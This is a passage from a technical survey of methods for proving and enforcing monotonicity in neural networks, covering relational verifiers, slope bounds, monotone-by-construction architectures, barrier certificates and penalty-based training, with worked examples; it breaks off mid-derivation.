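Three related methods also use the connection between the copies, but for other properties. One, the interleaving twin-network encoding (ITNE), tracks differences inside the network to certify global robustness. According to Banerjee and colleagues, RaVeN gives tighter bounds than ITNE and supports more activation functions.

Another method, RACoon, keeps separate linear bounds for each copy of the network but chooses them together. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) introduced it for universal perturbations and related problems. Suppose an attacker adds the same number t, between −2 and 2, to two inputs, and the network classifies each input correctly if that input's margin is at least 0. If the margins are at least 1 + t and 1 − t, either bound can be negative, so neither is enough on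 its own to prove its input safe. But the two bounds average 1 for every t, so at least one is positive and the network classifies at least one input correctly.

RACoon uses averages like this one to tune the bounds inside the network. For a neuron that may be on or off, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU(z), so the checker is free to choose α. Applying this to f_0.5 on [0, 2] shows why it matters which quantity the choice is meant to improve. The usual upper bound on the second neuron in the higher copy is x″/2, and the lower bound in the other copy is α(x′ − 1). Together they give

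f(x″) ≥ 0.75x″ and f(x′) ≤ (1 − 0.5α)x′ + 0.5α.

Setting α = 1 gives the smallest upper bound on f(x′) alone, but the bound on f(x″) − f(x′) is then −0.5. The best bound on the difference is −0.25, which we get by setting α = 0.5, so that both slopes are 0.75. This matches the bound from the relaxed two-copy program, and it still doesn't prove monotonicity. To prove it, we need either the difference constraint or a split.

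For monotonicity, a standard verifier can also tune the bounds this way if we give it the two-copy network with the difference as its output. This construction, from Boetius and Leue, turns the property into a bound on one network's output, which α,β-CROWN can handle. Banerjee and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN cannot verify monotonicity, but this is true only when it analyses each copy on its own.

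*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SABRE, the most recent of these methods. SABRE starts with RaVeN's bounds. If they are inconclusive, it picks a neuron whose difference δ has an unknown sign and considers δ ≥ 0 and δ ≤ 0 separately. In the first case, the neuron's output changes by between 0 and δ, and in the second by between δ and 0. Both ranges shrink to 0 when δ = 0, so the false gap of ⅓ in the example above disappears. To choose the neuron, SABRE estimates which split would tighten the final bound most.

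Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems for collision-avoidance networks and image classifiers, with time limits between seven minutes and two hours. RaVeN alone solved 115. Of the rest, SABRE solved 204, while two versions that split on whether individual neurons are on or off solved 93 and 98. On the CIFAR-10 problems, however, SABRE solved 23, fewer than the 28 and 31 solved by the versions that split neurons.

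For the image classifiers, each "global" problem covers only inputs that differ from one image by at most 12/256 in each pixel. The results therefore don't show that the method scales to a domain that contains all images.

They also do not show how well it would work for monotonicity, which Fukuda and colleagues did not test. If only one feature rises, the input of each neuron in the first hidden layer changes by that feature's weight times d, so the sign of every difference there is already known. SABRE's splits can therefore help only from the second hidden layer onwards. For f_0.5 on [−1, 2], the proof fails and SABRE would have nothing to split, so we would still need to split on the state of a neuron or on the input.

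### Bounding the slope over a region

The other fast check uses the slope form, which needs only one copy of the network. It computes a lower bound on the derivative with respect to a monotone feature over a region of inputs. If the bound is at least 0, the network is certified as monotone in that feature on that region.

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) develops such bounds mainly to calculate a limit on how fast a network's output can change. Where the ordinary derivative doesn't exist, the paper uses the Clarke derivative, which includes the slopes on all sides of the point and every value between them. For ReLU at 0, this is the interval from 0 to 1.

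The calculation has two stages. The first bounds the input of every neuron over the region, which shows whether each neuron is always on, is always off or could be either. The second passes slopes back from the output by the rule p = s·r, as in the exact encoding of deep networks. Here p and r are the slopes with respect to a neuron's input and output, and s is the neuron's switch. If the neuron could be on or off, s can now be any number between 0 and 1, not just 0 or 1.

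For f_0.5 on [0, 2], the slope is 1 − 0.5s, which lies between 0.5 and 1, so the network is certified. On [−1, 2], the slope is s₁ − 0.5s₂, and its lower bound of −0.5 is too low to certify the network. The same numbers multiplied d in the difference calculation. With one hidden layer and one rising feature, bounding the slope gives the same answer as bounding the difference, and splitting the interval at 0 lets both checks certify the network.

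In deeper networks, r is itself uncertain, and it matters how the checker bounds the product s·r. RecurJac, an earlier algorithm for bounding derivatives, uses fixed numbers when the sign of r is unknown: if r lies between R₁ < 0 and R₂ > 0, then p lies between R₁ and R₂. Shi and colleagues replace these numbers with sloped lines:

R₁(R₂ − r)/(R₂ − R₁) ≤ p ≤ R₂(r − R₁)/(R₂ − R₁).

DiffPoly bounds the change in a ReLU's output with the same two lines, because that change is also the change in the ReLU's input multiplied by some number between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues prove that no other straight lines give tighter bounds on s·r.

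The sloped lines help because they keep the connection between p and r. Suppose a network's slope in some feature is 1 + p − r, where p = sr, s is between 0 and 1, and r is between −1 and 1. This slope equals 1 − (1 − s)r, so it is never negative. Bounding p and r separately by fixed numbers allows p = −1 and r = 1 together, which gives a lower bound of −1 and fails to prove monotonicity. The sloped line gives p ≥ (r − 1)/2, so the slope is at least (1 − r)/2, which is never negative and therefore proves monotonicity in that feature.

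The improvement may be slight on small networks. Shi and colleagues computed upper bounds on how fast the output can change in tests on synthetic data. Their bound was about 1% lower than RecurJac's for a network with 32 neurons in each hidden layer, and 24% lower for one with 128. Splitting on neuron states for up to a minute lowered the larger network's bound further.

### The Adult income experiment

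Shi and colleagues also used their bounds to check monotonicity. They trained a network on Adult to predict whether a person has a high income, and took the first 100 people in the test data. For each person, they varied one feature between its lowest and highest values in the dataset and kept the others fixed. They counted the people for whom they could prove that the network's confidence in a high income always increases with the feature.

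| Feature | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved for any person that the confidence always decreases as one of these features increases. The sloped lines gave more proofs than RecurJac for every feature, but for at most eight more people out of 100.

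The percentages are lower limits on how often the network is monotone. A proof may fail only because the bound is loose, so the low figures for capital gain and capital loss don't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the network learned little monotonicity in those features. Their test was also stricter than monotonicity, since it required the lower bound on the slope to be above 0. If the confidence stayed flat over part of a feature's range and rose over the rest, it would be monotone but fail the test. To find out how many failures are real, the researchers would have needed an exact check or a search for counterexamples.

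Even the 98% for hours worked is far from a proof that the network is monotone in that feature, because each proof covers only a single line through one person's record. It guarantees that this person's predicted chance of a high income would rise with longer hours, but not that the same holds for someone of a different age or education. As the COMPAS example showed, a network can pass on every line through a record and still violate monotonicity elsewhere.

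For a global proof, the region must cover every setting of the other features. More neurons could then be either on or off, which would loosen the bounds on the slope. Splitting the region into smaller ones would tighten the bounds, but the Adult data used by Banerjee and colleagues have 87 features after encoding, and halving the range of each would produce 2⁸⁷ regions, or about 10²⁶. A practical checker can split only a few features or neurons, so it has to split the ones that improve the bounds most.

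## Architectures that are monotone by construction

Some architectures are monotone whatever weights training produces. For each one, a short proof covers every network with that architecture, so trained networks don't need a checker. But each architecture excludes some functions, adds parameters or makes training harder.

### Non-negative weights

The simplest form has no negative weights and only non-decreasing activation functions. Suppose a layer with weight matrix W and constants b receives y′ ≤ y″. Then

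(Wy″ + b) − (Wy′ + b) = W(y″ − y′) ≥ 0,

because every product in W(y″ − y′) multiplies two non-negative numbers. The activation function keeps the order, so the next layer also receives ordered values. Repeating this step up to the output gives f(x′) ≤ f(x″).

The two inputs in an ordered pair have the same free features, so the first-layer weights on those features multiply differences of 0 and can have either sign. Allowing either sign is equivalent to giving the network both the free feature c and its negative −c, with non-negative weights on each. From the second layer on, every weight must be non-negative, because each neuron may by then depend on a monotone feature. If the output should fall as a feature rises, that feature's first-layer weights must be zero or negative.

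Ordinary training would soon make some weights negative. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) resets such weights to 0, or to a random number close to 0, after each training step. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto describe the usual alternative in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025), which is to train an unrestricted weight w but compute the output with |w| or w² instead.

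In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) tried both methods on a function of one input. When they reset negative weights to 0 every 30 passes through the data, 32.3% of the weights were exactly 0 after 120 passes. R², a measure of fit that equals 1 for perfect predictions, fell from 0.98 to 0.76, so they used absolute values from then on.

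Starting weights also matter more than in an ordinary network, where positive and negative weights largely cancel in each neuron's sum. When all weights are non-negative, nothing cancels and values can grow from layer to layer. Fingerhut and colleagues therefore give a neuron with n inputs an average starting weight of 1.4/n. With 5/n, the network failed to fit the function.

### What ReLU rules out

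With ReLU activations, non-negative weights rule out non-convex functions as well as decreasing ones. The slope in a monotone feature is the sum of the weight products along the paths whose neurons are all on. Raising the feature can turn neurons on but never off, and every product is non-negative, so the slope never decreases. Sartor and colleagues state the general result that every network of this kind is convex, because a composition of increasing convex functions is convex. The network is also convex in the free features, since the first layer is linear in them too.

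The running example with a = 0.5 is monotone, but its slope drops from 1 to 0.5 at x = 1, so it is concave. A network with ReLU and non-negative weights computes a convex function, so it can't approximate f_0.5 closely. A convex function's value at 1 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 2. For f_0.5, that average is 0.75, while f_0.5(1) = 1. If a convex function is within e of f_0.5 at all three points, then 1 − e ≤ 0.75 + e, so e is at least 0.125. The line 0.75x + 0.125 achieves this minimum error, and adding neurons can't reduce it.

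An extra thousand dollars of income would have to raise a credit score at least as much for a rich applicant as for a poor one.

These networks also can't represent some convex functions. Because raising x₂ can't reduce the slope in x₁, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 must add at least as much to the output when x₂ = 1 as when x₂ = 0. For the maximum of two inputs, it adds 0 when x₂ = 1 and 1 when x₂ = 0. By the same reasoning as before, any such network with both features monotone has an error of at least 0.25 at some input. Bollig's network can compute the maximum exactly only because it has negative weights.

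Designers long avoided convexity by using bounded activations such as the sigmoid. Sartor and colleagues point out two drawbacks. The sigmoid is nearly flat for large positive or negative inputs, so the gradients used in training become tiny there. The network's output is also bounded, so it levels off outside the range of the training data even if the real trend continues.

### Adding a reflected ReLU

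The reflection of ReLU, −ReLU(−z) = min(z, 0), keeps negative values and replaces positive ones with zero. It never decreases, so the monotonicity proof still applies. But a reflected neuron is on when its input is negative, so raising a feature can turn it off and lower the slope. This makes f_0.5 possible with non-negative weights:

f_0.5(x) = 0.5x + 0.5 + 0.5·min(x − 1, 0).

Up to x = 1, the last term has slope 0.5, so the total slope is 1. Above x = 1, the last term is 0, so the total slope is 0.5. On this domain x equals ReLU(x), so the first term is a ReLU neuron.

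One hidden layer that mixes the two activations is still not enough. Consider a ramp that is flat, then rises, then is flat again. With one input and positive weights, a ReLU neuron that is on anywhere is on at the right end, and a reflected neuron that is on anywhere is on at the left end. If the function is flat at both ends, no neuron is ever on and the function is constant. Two layers can produce the ramp:

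ReLU(min(αx − 0.5, 0) + 1).

This is 0 for x ≤ −0.5/α and 1 for x ≥ 0.5/α. We can make the rise between these points as steep as we like by increasing α.

Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, built a practical layer on this idea. In the notation of *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025), it computes

h = ρ^s(|Wᵀ|_t x + b).

The vector t has one entry per input. An entry of 1 replaces the input's weights with their absolute values, −1 replaces them with the negatives of those values, and 0, used for free features, leaves them unchanged. After the first layer, every entry of t is 1. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) summarises the design as using convex, concave and bounded versions of ρ, all derived from one activation. For ReLU, these are ReLU itself, its reflection and a function that limits its input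 to a fixed range. The designer chooses in advance how many neurons use each version and records these numbers in s.

The particle study used these layers to model a fluid's internal energy, which must rise with entropy, fall with volume and be convex in both. The researchers set t to 1 for entropy and −1 for volume and used only convex activations. They state that the network can still approximate any suitable function, but with these activations that can be true at most for convex functions.

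### Why alternating activations are enough

Runje and Shankaranarayana's approximation proof relied on the bounded activation and needed more layers as the number of features grew, yet their networks worked well with only a few layers. Sartor and colleagues explain this with a stronger theorem. They define an activation as saturating on the left if it approaches a finite limit as its input goes to −∞, and on the right if it does so as its input goes to +∞. ReLU saturates on the left, and its reflection saturates on the right.

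One theorem covers networks with three hidden layers, non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations that saturate on alternating sides (left-right-left or right-left-right). Such a network can approximate any monotone function as closely as we like at any finite set of inputs.

The proof constructs a staircase from the n inputs, numbered so that the required outputs never decrease from one to the next, with ReLU, reflected ReLU and ReLU as the activations.

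1. Whenever j > i, at least one feature is larger at x_j than at x_i. A first-layer neuron that looks at this feature can be 0 at x_i and positive at x_j.
2. For each i, a second-layer neuron combines these values. Its output is −1 at x_i and 0 at every later input.
3. For each i, a third-layer neuron adds up the second-layer outputs for all earlier inputs, with large weights and the constant 1. Its output is 0 at every earlier input and 1 at x_i and every later one.
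4. The output layer multiplies the third-layer neuron for x_i by the step f(x_i) − f(x_{i−1}), which is never negative, and adds everything up.

(The paper allows ties between equal outputs to be broken in any order, but the first step then fails if a higher input comes before a lower one. Putting the lower input first fixes the proof.)

To cover a whole box, we can use a fine grid as the set of inputs. Within each cell, the function and the network each lie between their own values at the cell's lowest and highest corners, so they differ by little more than the function's rise across the cell. If the function is continuous, this rise shrinks to 0 as the grid gets finer.

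The theorem also extends to functions with free features, at any finite set of inputs. If the network receives both the free features c and their negatives −c, one input can be below another only if both have the same c, so a partially monotone function becomes monotone in the new inputs.

This doesn't guarantee a network of practical size. A grid with ten values for each of 13 features has 10¹³ points, and two of the construction's layers have a neuron for each point. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find suitable weights.

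Alternating activations have one more consequence, which looks paradoxical at first. Suppose every weight is zero or negative and every activation is an ordinary ReLU. Each layer then reverses the order, so an even number of layers preserves it. For non-negative c and w,

−c·ReLU(−wx + b) = c·min(wx − b, 0).

The two minus signs turn a ReLU into a reflected ReLU with non-negative weights. For example,

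f_0.5(x) = 1.5 − 0.5·ReLU(2 − x) − 0.5·ReLU(1 − x)

has four weights, all of them negative. A network with four layers of this kind alternates between ReLU and its reflection, so it can approximate every monotone function, whereas the same network with non-negative weights can only be convex.

### Letting a weight's sign choose the activation

Networks with only negative weights are hard to train. If all the biases start at 0 and the inputs are positive, every first-layer neuron is off and the gradient is 0. If the inputs are negative, the first layer's outputs are positive and switch off the second layer.

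Sartor and colleagues therefore drop the restriction on signs. They split the weight matrix into its positive part W⁺ = max(W, 0) and its negative part W⁻ = min(W, 0), and compute

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where σ is a non-decreasing activation. The first term rises with x. In the second, σ(−x) falls as x rises, but its weights are negative, so this term rises too. With ReLU, a positive weight w contributes w·ReLU(x) and a negative one contributes |w|·min(x, 0). Training can thus move a weight from one activation to the other by taking it through 0.

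For the running example, let z = x − 1. The weights 0.5 and −1 give

f_0.5 = 0.5·ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) + 1,

with slope 1 below z = 0 and 0.5 above. The paper also gives a version that applies the activation after the weights, σ(W⁺x + b) − σ(W⁻x + b). Stacking at least four such layers is enough to approximate any monotone function.

Both versions are monotone in every input, so a free feature c has to enter as the pair c and −c. Each layer needs a second matrix multiplication, which caused no noticeable delay in the networks that Sartor and colleagues tested. They trained with the default initial weights of the PyTorch library. It is an open question whether activations that saturate on neither side, such as a ReLU with a small positive slope for negative inputs, would also work.

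### Minima and maxima of linear functions

Taking the minimum or maximum of several increasing functions gives another increasing function. Sill used this in *Monotonic Networks* (1997) to build networks of the form

f(x) = min over k of max over j of (w_kj·x + b_kj),

where the weights on monotone features are non-negative. Each k is a group of linear functions. The network takes the largest value in each group and then the smallest of these. Weights on free features can have either sign.

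The running example, f_0.5(x) = min(x, 0.5x + 0.5), needs two groups with one function each. The maximum of two inputs needs one group with the functions x₁ and x₂. Any monotone ReLU network has an exact form of this kind, because every continuous piecewise linear function on a box is a minimum of maxima of its own linear pieces. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

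A network with K groups of J linear functions has K × J × (d + 1) parameters for d features, or 1,400 for ten groups of ten functions and 13 features. Training is slow because a single linear function determines the output at each input. One training example therefore usually adjusts only that function's weights, and functions that never determine the output do not improve.

### Lattices

A lattice stores a value at each corner of a grid and interpolates between them. For two features between 0 and 1, the four corner values θ give

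f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)θ₀₀ + x₁(1 − x₂)θ₁₀ + (1 − x₁)x₂θ₀₁ + x₁x₂θ₁₁.

The slope in x₁ is (1 − x₂)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + x₂(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁). It is non-negative for every x₂ exactly when θ₁₀ ≥ θ₀₀ and θ₁₁ ≥ θ₀₁. Ordering the values along each edge in the direction of a monotone feature is therefore necessary and sufficient for monotonicity. Edges in the direction of a free feature need no ordering.

A feature can have more than two grid points. A lattice with grid points at 0, 1 and 2 and outputs 0, 1 and 1.5 represents f_0.5 exactly. The maximum of two inputs is harder to represent, because interpolating its corner values 0, 1, 1 and 1 gives 0.75 at (½, ½), where the maximum is 0.5. A finer grid reduces this error.

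The number of parameters in a lattice grows exponentially with the number of features. With two grid values per feature, 13 features need 2¹³ = 8,192 corner values, and making the function monotone in four of those features takes 4 × 2¹² = 16,384 inequalities. With 28 features, there are about 268 million corner values. Training must keep all the inequalities satisfied as it changes the values. Deep Lattice Networks (You et al., 2017) limit this growth by combining many small lattices that each receive only a few features.

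### Integrals of a positive network

A function rises if its slope is positive, so we can let a network g compute the slope and integrate it. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019) use this idea in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*. For one monotone feature x and free features c,

f(x, c) = β(c) + ∫₀ˣ g(t, c) dt, with g(t, c) ≥ 0.

Both g and β can be ordinary networks with weights of either sign, as long as the last step of g makes its output non-negative, for example by taking an exponential. Free features can therefore enter without restriction. For f_0.5, g is 1 up to t = 1 and 0.5 beyond.

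This construction is harder to use with several monotone features. If g also depends on a second monotone feature x₂, f may fall as x₂ rises. For example, g(t, x₂) = 2 − x₂ gives f = x₁(2 − x₂), which falls as x₂ rises when x₁ is positive. A sum of separate integrals, one per monotone feature, is monotone in all of them, but raising x₁ then has the same effect whatever the value of x₂, so the sum cannot represent the maximum of two inputs. Feeding such sums into further integrals allows some interaction between features.

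Each prediction also takes many evaluations of g, because a computer approximates the integral with a sum. A sum over 50 points takes 50 evaluations.

The sum may not be monotone in x if its evaluation points move with x. With only the midpoint, the sum is x·g(x/2). If g is 1 up to t = 0.45 and has dropped to 0.1 by t = 0.55, this sum falls from 0.9 at x = 0.9 to 0.11 at x = 1.1. Using more points makes such falls smaller but doesn't rule them out. To avoid the problem, we can evaluate g at fixed values of t, interpolate linearly between them and integrate the resulting piecewise linear function exactly.

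### A slope limit and a linear term

If no slope of a network h is below −λ, adding λ times a feature makes the slope in that feature non-negative. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2023), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, use

f(x) = h(x) + λ·(sum of the monotone features),

where every slope of h lies between −λ and λ. The slope of f in a monotone feature then lies between 0 and 2λ. A free feature gets no linear term, so its slope stays between −λ and λ.

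The design adds only the parameter λ, but it limits how fast the output can change. With λ = 0.4, the steepest possible slope is 0.8, too shallow for f_0.5. With λ = 0.5, the design can represent f_0.5 by setting h to 0.5x up to x = 1 and 0.5 after that. The limit is useful when the output should also be robust, since changing one monotone feature by δ can change the output by at most 2λδ.

Training enforces the limit by rescaling each layer's weights so that the product of the layers' slope limits is at most λ. This product is often much larger than the network's actual steepest slope, so h may be unable to reach a slope of λ. Sartor and colleagues note that the design depends on very specific activations to counter this.

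Depth may make these networks harder to train. Fingerhut and colleagues fitted a wavy function of one input with the difference of two of them. R² was 0.98 with four layers but 0.75 with eight. With sign-constrained networks in their place, R² was 0.99 with four layers and 1.00 with eight. All the designs used the same training settings, so tuning the settings separately for each design might narrow the gap.

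### Exact output ranges from two corners

Monotonicity makes other properties easier to check. Suppose a network f is monotone in all its features and its inputs lie in a box with lowest corner l and highest corner u. Every input is between l and u, so every output is between f(l) and f(u). The network reaches both values, so running it on just l and u gives exact bounds on its output. Computing exact bounds for a general ReLU network can take exponential time.

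For example, the rule "the output stays below 5" holds on the box exactly when f(u) < 5. To find how far the score of an input x can move when each feature changes by up to δ, we evaluate the network twice, once with every feature of x lowered by δ and once with every feature raised by δ.

If some features are free, a checker still has to search, but only over those features. In the COMPAS example, it can find the highest output by setting the 4 monotone features to their upper limits and searching over the other 9.

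For networks with non-negative weights, interval arithmetic gives the same exact result, because it then simply runs the network at both corners. In its original form, with the weight −0.5, interval arithmetic put the output of f_0.5 between −0.5 and 2. With the reflected ReLU, it gives

0.5·0 + 0.5 + 0.5·(−1) = 0 and 0.5·2 + 0.5 + 0.5·0 = 1.5,

which is the true range.

### Subtracting one monotone network from another

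Fingerhut and colleagues carry the two-corner method over to functions that aren't monotone. They train the difference of two monotone networks,

f(x) = p(x) − q(x).

On a box from l to u, p is smallest at l and q is largest at u, so f is at least p(l) − q(u). Likewise, f is at most p(u) − q(l). These bounds form the enclosure, and computing them takes two runs of each network.

The enclosure may be much wider than the true range. In the running example with a = 2, we can take p(x) = x and q(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1). On [0, 2], p and q both run from 0 to 2, so the enclosure is [−2, 2], while the true range is [0, 1].

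The split p(x) = min(x, 1), q(x) = ReLU(x − 1) of the same function gives the enclosure [−1, 1], which is the narrowest that any split of f_2 can give. Since f_2 rises by 1 and then falls by 1, p must rise by at least 1 on the first half and q by at least 1 on the second. The width of the enclosure is the total rise of p plus the total rise of q, so it is at least 2.

Fingerhut and colleagues prove the same bound in general. For each path from l to u along which no feature decreases, let the total variation of f be the sum of the sizes of its rises and falls. The enclosure is at least as wide as the largest total variation over all such paths, and some pair of monotone functions gives an enclosure of exactly that width.

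*Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) obtains similar bounds for networks already trained in the ordinary way. The method first bounds the slope in each feature. It then evaluates the network at two opposite corners and widens the result wherever the slope may have either sign. For f_2 on [0, 2], the slope lies between −1 and 1 and the network outputs 0 at both ends. The method widens this by 1 × 2 in each direction, which gives [−2, 2] again. This is the same as writing f_2(x) as the difference between f_2(x) + x and x, both of which are increasing. For f_0.5, the slope bounds of 0.5 and 1 already prove monotonicity, so the method does no widening and returns the exact range [0, 1.5].

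Building the split into the network lets training improve it. Fingerhut and colleagues add β times the width of the enclosure to the training loss. They tested this on sin x + 0.3·sin 3x + 0.05x, for x between −3 and 3. With β = 0, the enclosures were 1.82 times as wide as the sampled output ranges. With β = 0.05, the ratio was 1.004 and R² rose from 0.985 to 0.988. Too large a β flattens the learned function, and with β = 1, R² fell to 0.939. Results were similar for a network that predicts the water levels in two connected tanks.

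These ratios come from short intervals, on which a wavy function usually only rises or only falls. On an interval that contains a whole peak, such as [0, 2] for f_2, even the best split leaves the enclosure wider than the true range.

They also compared the enclosure with CROWN, which computes linear bounds for each neuron, and α-CROWN, which tunes those bounds. All three methods bounded the same networks, trained with β = 0, on intervals of width 0.1. The numbers are again ratios to the sampled range:

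| Layers | Two corners | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

With eight layers, the two-corner method took 0.21 milliseconds, CROWN 54 milliseconds and α-CROWN 4.3 seconds. Interval arithmetic gives the same enclosure as the two-corner method but took about eleven times as long. Fingerhut and colleagues could not tell how much of that difference came from the software.

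With 100 inputs, the enclosure was 1.17 times the sampled range, compared with 360 times for a standard method applied to an ordinary network. This result is weaker than it looks because the ordinary network had an R² below 0.9 in at least one training run, and the paper's appendix excludes such networks from comparisons. With 20 inputs, where this problem did not arise, the ratios were 1.07 and 1.77.

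The restrictions reduce accuracy only slightly. On the wavy function, the tanks and a pendulum, average R² was within 0.011 of an ordinary network's. However, the design doesn't make the difference p − q monotone. The enclosure can't prove that the difference is monotone either, because it bounds single outputs and so has the same weakness as the separate intervals for two copies.

### A max-monotone network for safety certificates

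*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses a monotone network to prove that a physical system never enters a dangerous state. The system moves from state x to state F(x) at each step, and F is monotone. In a road network, for example, denser traffic now means traffic at least as dense one step later. The researchers don't have a formula for F, but they can query a simulator.

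The proof needs a function B, called a barrier certificate, and a threshold δ. B must be at most δ at every starting state and above δ at every unsafe state. Whenever B(x) ≤ δ, B(F(x)) must also be at most δ. B then never exceeds δ as the system runs, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

If B is also monotone, it is enough to divide the states into finitely many boxes and test each one. A box with lowest corner l and highest corner u passes if B(l) ≤ δ implies B(F(u)) ≤ δ. Any state x in the box with B(x) ≤ δ also has B(l) ≤ δ, so if the box passes, B(F(x)) ≤ B(F(u)) ≤ δ. The method requires every state above an unsafe state to be unsafe too, as when states are unsafe because traffic density exceeds a limit.

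To represent B, Alavi and colleagues extend Sill's design to what they call a max-monotone network:

N(x) = min over j of N_j(g_j(x)).

Each g_j for j ≥ 1 is a maximum of linear functions with non-negative weights, and g₀ is the largest coordinate of x. Each N_j is a small network with one input, non-negative weights and a non-decreasing activation. If the N_j leave their inputs unchanged, the design reduces to Sill's minimum of maxima. The paper proves that such networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded partial derivatives on the unit box. The design has no free features, since the method needs B to be monotone in every coordinate.

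Alavi and colleagues certified a model of 1,000 road segments in 542 seconds with 151,001 simulator samples. They also certified a network of 13,659 oscillators, based on a model of a power grid, in 787 seconds with 13,666 samples. Two earlier methods ran out of memory or failed to finish within 12 hours, but those methods do not use monotonicity, so their problem was harder.

Part of the success comes from looking many steps ahead. In the K-step version of the proof, B has to stay at or below δ only after it has done so for K steps in a row. For two road segments, four boxes were enough with K = 100, but the same four failed with K = 1, where the proof needed 103,000. The 1,000-segment proof used K = 50,000.

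To test the max-monotone design itself, the researchers replaced it with an ordinary network with non-negative weights and then with Sill's design, both about the same size. Neither produced a certificate within 12 hours for the road model or for a population model with 2,000 species. The max-monotone network took 542 seconds for the road model and 62 seconds for the population model.

However, the test problems suit the new design. In all of them, a state is unsafe exactly when its largest coordinate exceeds a limit, and g₀ computes that coordinate directly. An ordinary network with non-negative weights can also express such a rule, because the sum of ReLU(xᵢ − t) over all coordinates is 0 exactly when none of them exceeds t. The failures therefore arose in training, and Alavi and colleagues caution against concluding that the other designs can't represent a certificate. The results don't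 show how the designs would compare if, for example, danger depended on a weighted total of the coordinates.

The certificates also depend on F being monotone. The researchers assume this based on what they know about traffic, populations and oscillators, because monotonicity is a property of pairs of inputs and no finite number of simulator queries can prove it.

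## Training with penalties, counterexamples and repeated checks

We can train an ordinary network and discourage monotonicity violations as it learns, instead of restricting its architecture. The network can then have weights of either sign, but training alone doesn't guarantee monotonicity. A guarantee requires a check after training or a correction to the network's outputs.

### A penalty on negative slopes

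Liu and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss L(f), which measures the error on the training data. Training minimises

L(f) + λ·R(f), where R(f) is the average over x of Σ_ℓ max(0, −∂f/∂x_ℓ)².

The sum runs over the monotone features, and the average covers the whole box, with every input equally likely. A non-negative slope adds no penalty. The weight λ determines how much violations count relative to prediction errors. Computing the average exactly is too hard, so each training step estimates it from 1,024 new random inputs.

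In the running example f_a, the slope is 1 − a on the upper half of the domain, so the penalty is R = ½(a − 1)² for a > 1. With a = 2 it is 0.5, and training can reduce it by lowering a.

However, the sampled penalty can have zero gradient for a parameter that affects the violation. Write the network as x − a·ReLU(x − t), with t = 1. Moving t to 2 would also remove the violation, because the output would then rise over the whole domain. But the slope at any sampled input is either 1 or 1 − a, and a small change in t changes neither value, so the gradient of the sampled penalty with respect to t is zero. The true average, ½(2 − t)(a − 1)², does fall as t grows. Liu and colleagues argue from the theory of stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on random samples, that the penalty will shrink. That theory assumes that sampled gradients are correct on average, which is not true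 here for the constants of ReLU neurons.

Penalising pairs of outputs avoids this problem because the difference f(x′) − f(x″) depends on t when x′ is below t and x″ is above it. Sill and Abu-Mostafa introduced such a penalty in *Monotonicity Hints* (1997). According to *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, 2020), they applied it to random ordered pairs drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the training inputs.

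*GC-ART* (2026) trains a curve that adjusts the brightness of images before a network classifies them. Where the curve falls, it reverses the order of light and dark, so training evaluates it at 32 evenly spaced inputs and penalises every fall from one input to the next, with a weight of 10. The paper notes that this doesn't guarantee monotonicity, since the curve could still fall and recover between two neighbouring inputs.

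### What the samples miss

A penalty of zero on a sample proves only that the slopes at the sampled inputs are non-negative. In a ReLU network, the slopes are constant within each linear region, so zero penalty on a sample that reached every region would prove the network monotone. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and random samples easily miss the small ones.

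Uniform samples also become sparser as features are added. In the earlier example, the violation is confined to a tenth of the range of each feature. With three features, about one of the 1,024 samples lands in that region at every step, but with 13, one lands there about every ten billion steps. Even 10,000 steps produce only about ten million inputs, as many as a grid with three or four values for each of 13 features. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that the samples from thousands of training steps together cover the domain well.

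They ran into this problem with Blog Feedback, a dataset for predicting how many comments a blog post will receive. It has 276 features, 8 of them monotone. They added a linear layer that compresses the other 268 into 10 numbers, which leaves 18 dimensions to sample. This is safe because a network that is monotone in the 8 features for every setting of the 10 numbers is also monotone in them for every setting of the original 268.

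Uniform samples may also rarely land where the data are. Suppose four features count different kinds of past convictions, and almost everyone's counts lie in the lowest tenth of each range. Only one uniform sample in 10,000 has all four counts that low. Penalising slopes at the training inputs instead would cover this corner but leave the rest of the box unpenalised.

*Monotonicity Regularization* (2022) finds that this choice of points determines where the trained network is monotone, and that earlier penalties gave monotonicity in only a small part of the input space. It proposes applying the penalty at mixtures of training inputs and random points instead. For example, a record with no convictions can be averaged with a uniform random point, with a random weight between 0 and 1 on the record. Whenever that weight is at least 0.9, the result lies in the corner with few convictions, so at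 least a tenth of the mixed points lie there. The others are spread between the record and the rest of the box. A narrow violation can still fall between the mixed points.

### Why the penalty needs a margin

Liu and colleagues found that training with R always left the smallest slope slightly below zero. The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose the data favour a = 2, so that the training loss is (a − 2)². Training then minimises

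(a − 2)² + ½λ(a − 1)²,

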